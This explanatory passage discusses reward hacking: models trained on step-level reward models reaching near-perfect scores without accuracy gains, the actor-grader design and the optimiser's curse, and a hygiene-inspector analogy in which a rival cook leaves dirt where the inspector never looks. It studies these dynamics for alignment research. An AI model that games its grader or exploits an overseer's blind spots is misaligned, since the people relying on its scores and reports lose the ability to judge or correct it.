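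Training can find such errors without a human attacker. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied reward models that grade each step of reasoning. Language models trained on these grades reached nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from style.

A reward model's false prediction can become a preference in the model it trains. If a language model learns to favour a style because the reward model scored that style highly, correcting the reward model afterwards won't by itself remove the preference, so an engineer should test the two models separately.

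### Do an agent's values have to withstand worst-case inputs?

Some proposals for building safe AI pair an actor, which suggests plans, with a grader, which scores them. The actor tries to find the plan with the highest score. Critics argue that this design makes the actor look for adversarial inputs, because a plan that fools the grader can score higher than any plan it scores accurately.

Ordinary errors are enough to make a grader overrate the plan it scores highest. Suppose every plan is really worth 0 and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 10 plans will average about 1.5, and among a million plans about 4.9. This is the optimiser's curse, and searching for the grader's weaknesses makes it worse. The critics doubt that a smarter grader would solve the problem, since the actor would get smarter too. They also expect it to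 arise as much for simple goals, such as making diamonds, as for complicated human values.

They would rather build an agent that cares about the outcome itself. Imagine a cook who wants a clean kitchen and a rival who wants a high score from the hygiene inspector. The two behave alike until they learn that the inspector never looks behind the fridge, which gives only the rival a reason to leave dirt there. The first cook thinks about cleaning and has no reason to search for arrangements that merely look clean. On this view, the first cook's values don't have to hold up under every possible input, because that cook isn't searching for the inputs that would make them fail.

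The belief-correction test distinguishes the two cooks. If they learn that a plan leaves dirt behind the fridge, the cook who wants a clean kitchen drops the plan. The rival keeps it, because the rival has no false belief to correct and consistently wants the high score.

Defenders of robustness reply that a capable planner will be good at finding any way to raise the score its own values assign. An agent's idea of a clean kitchen is a learned measure with errors, so a powerful search may find plans that satisfy the measure without producing a clean kitchen. They add that agents that search less hard may lose out to those that search harder.

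The critics answer that exhaustive search wastes effort because the agent has to defend its values against its own planning. The agent could instead consider plans similar to ones that have worked before. If its world model predicts that a plan will only fool it into thinking the kitchen is clean, it has no reason to choose that plan.

The dispute is therefore about whether an agent would encounter the errors in its values during ordinary planning. The results on reward models show that training can exploit a separate grader, but not that a trained agent would exploit its own values in the same way.

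*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the main system's training signal, and less likely if the main system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. A more optimistic argument is that answers which fool a reward model will turn up among those that people review, so developers can correct the errors by collecting more labels. This works only if the reviewers recognise the bad answers.

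Shopping agents need some robustness whichever side is right about planning, because other people have a reason to look for their weaknesses. Seip and Hein point out that a seller can test several altered pictures and post the one that works best.
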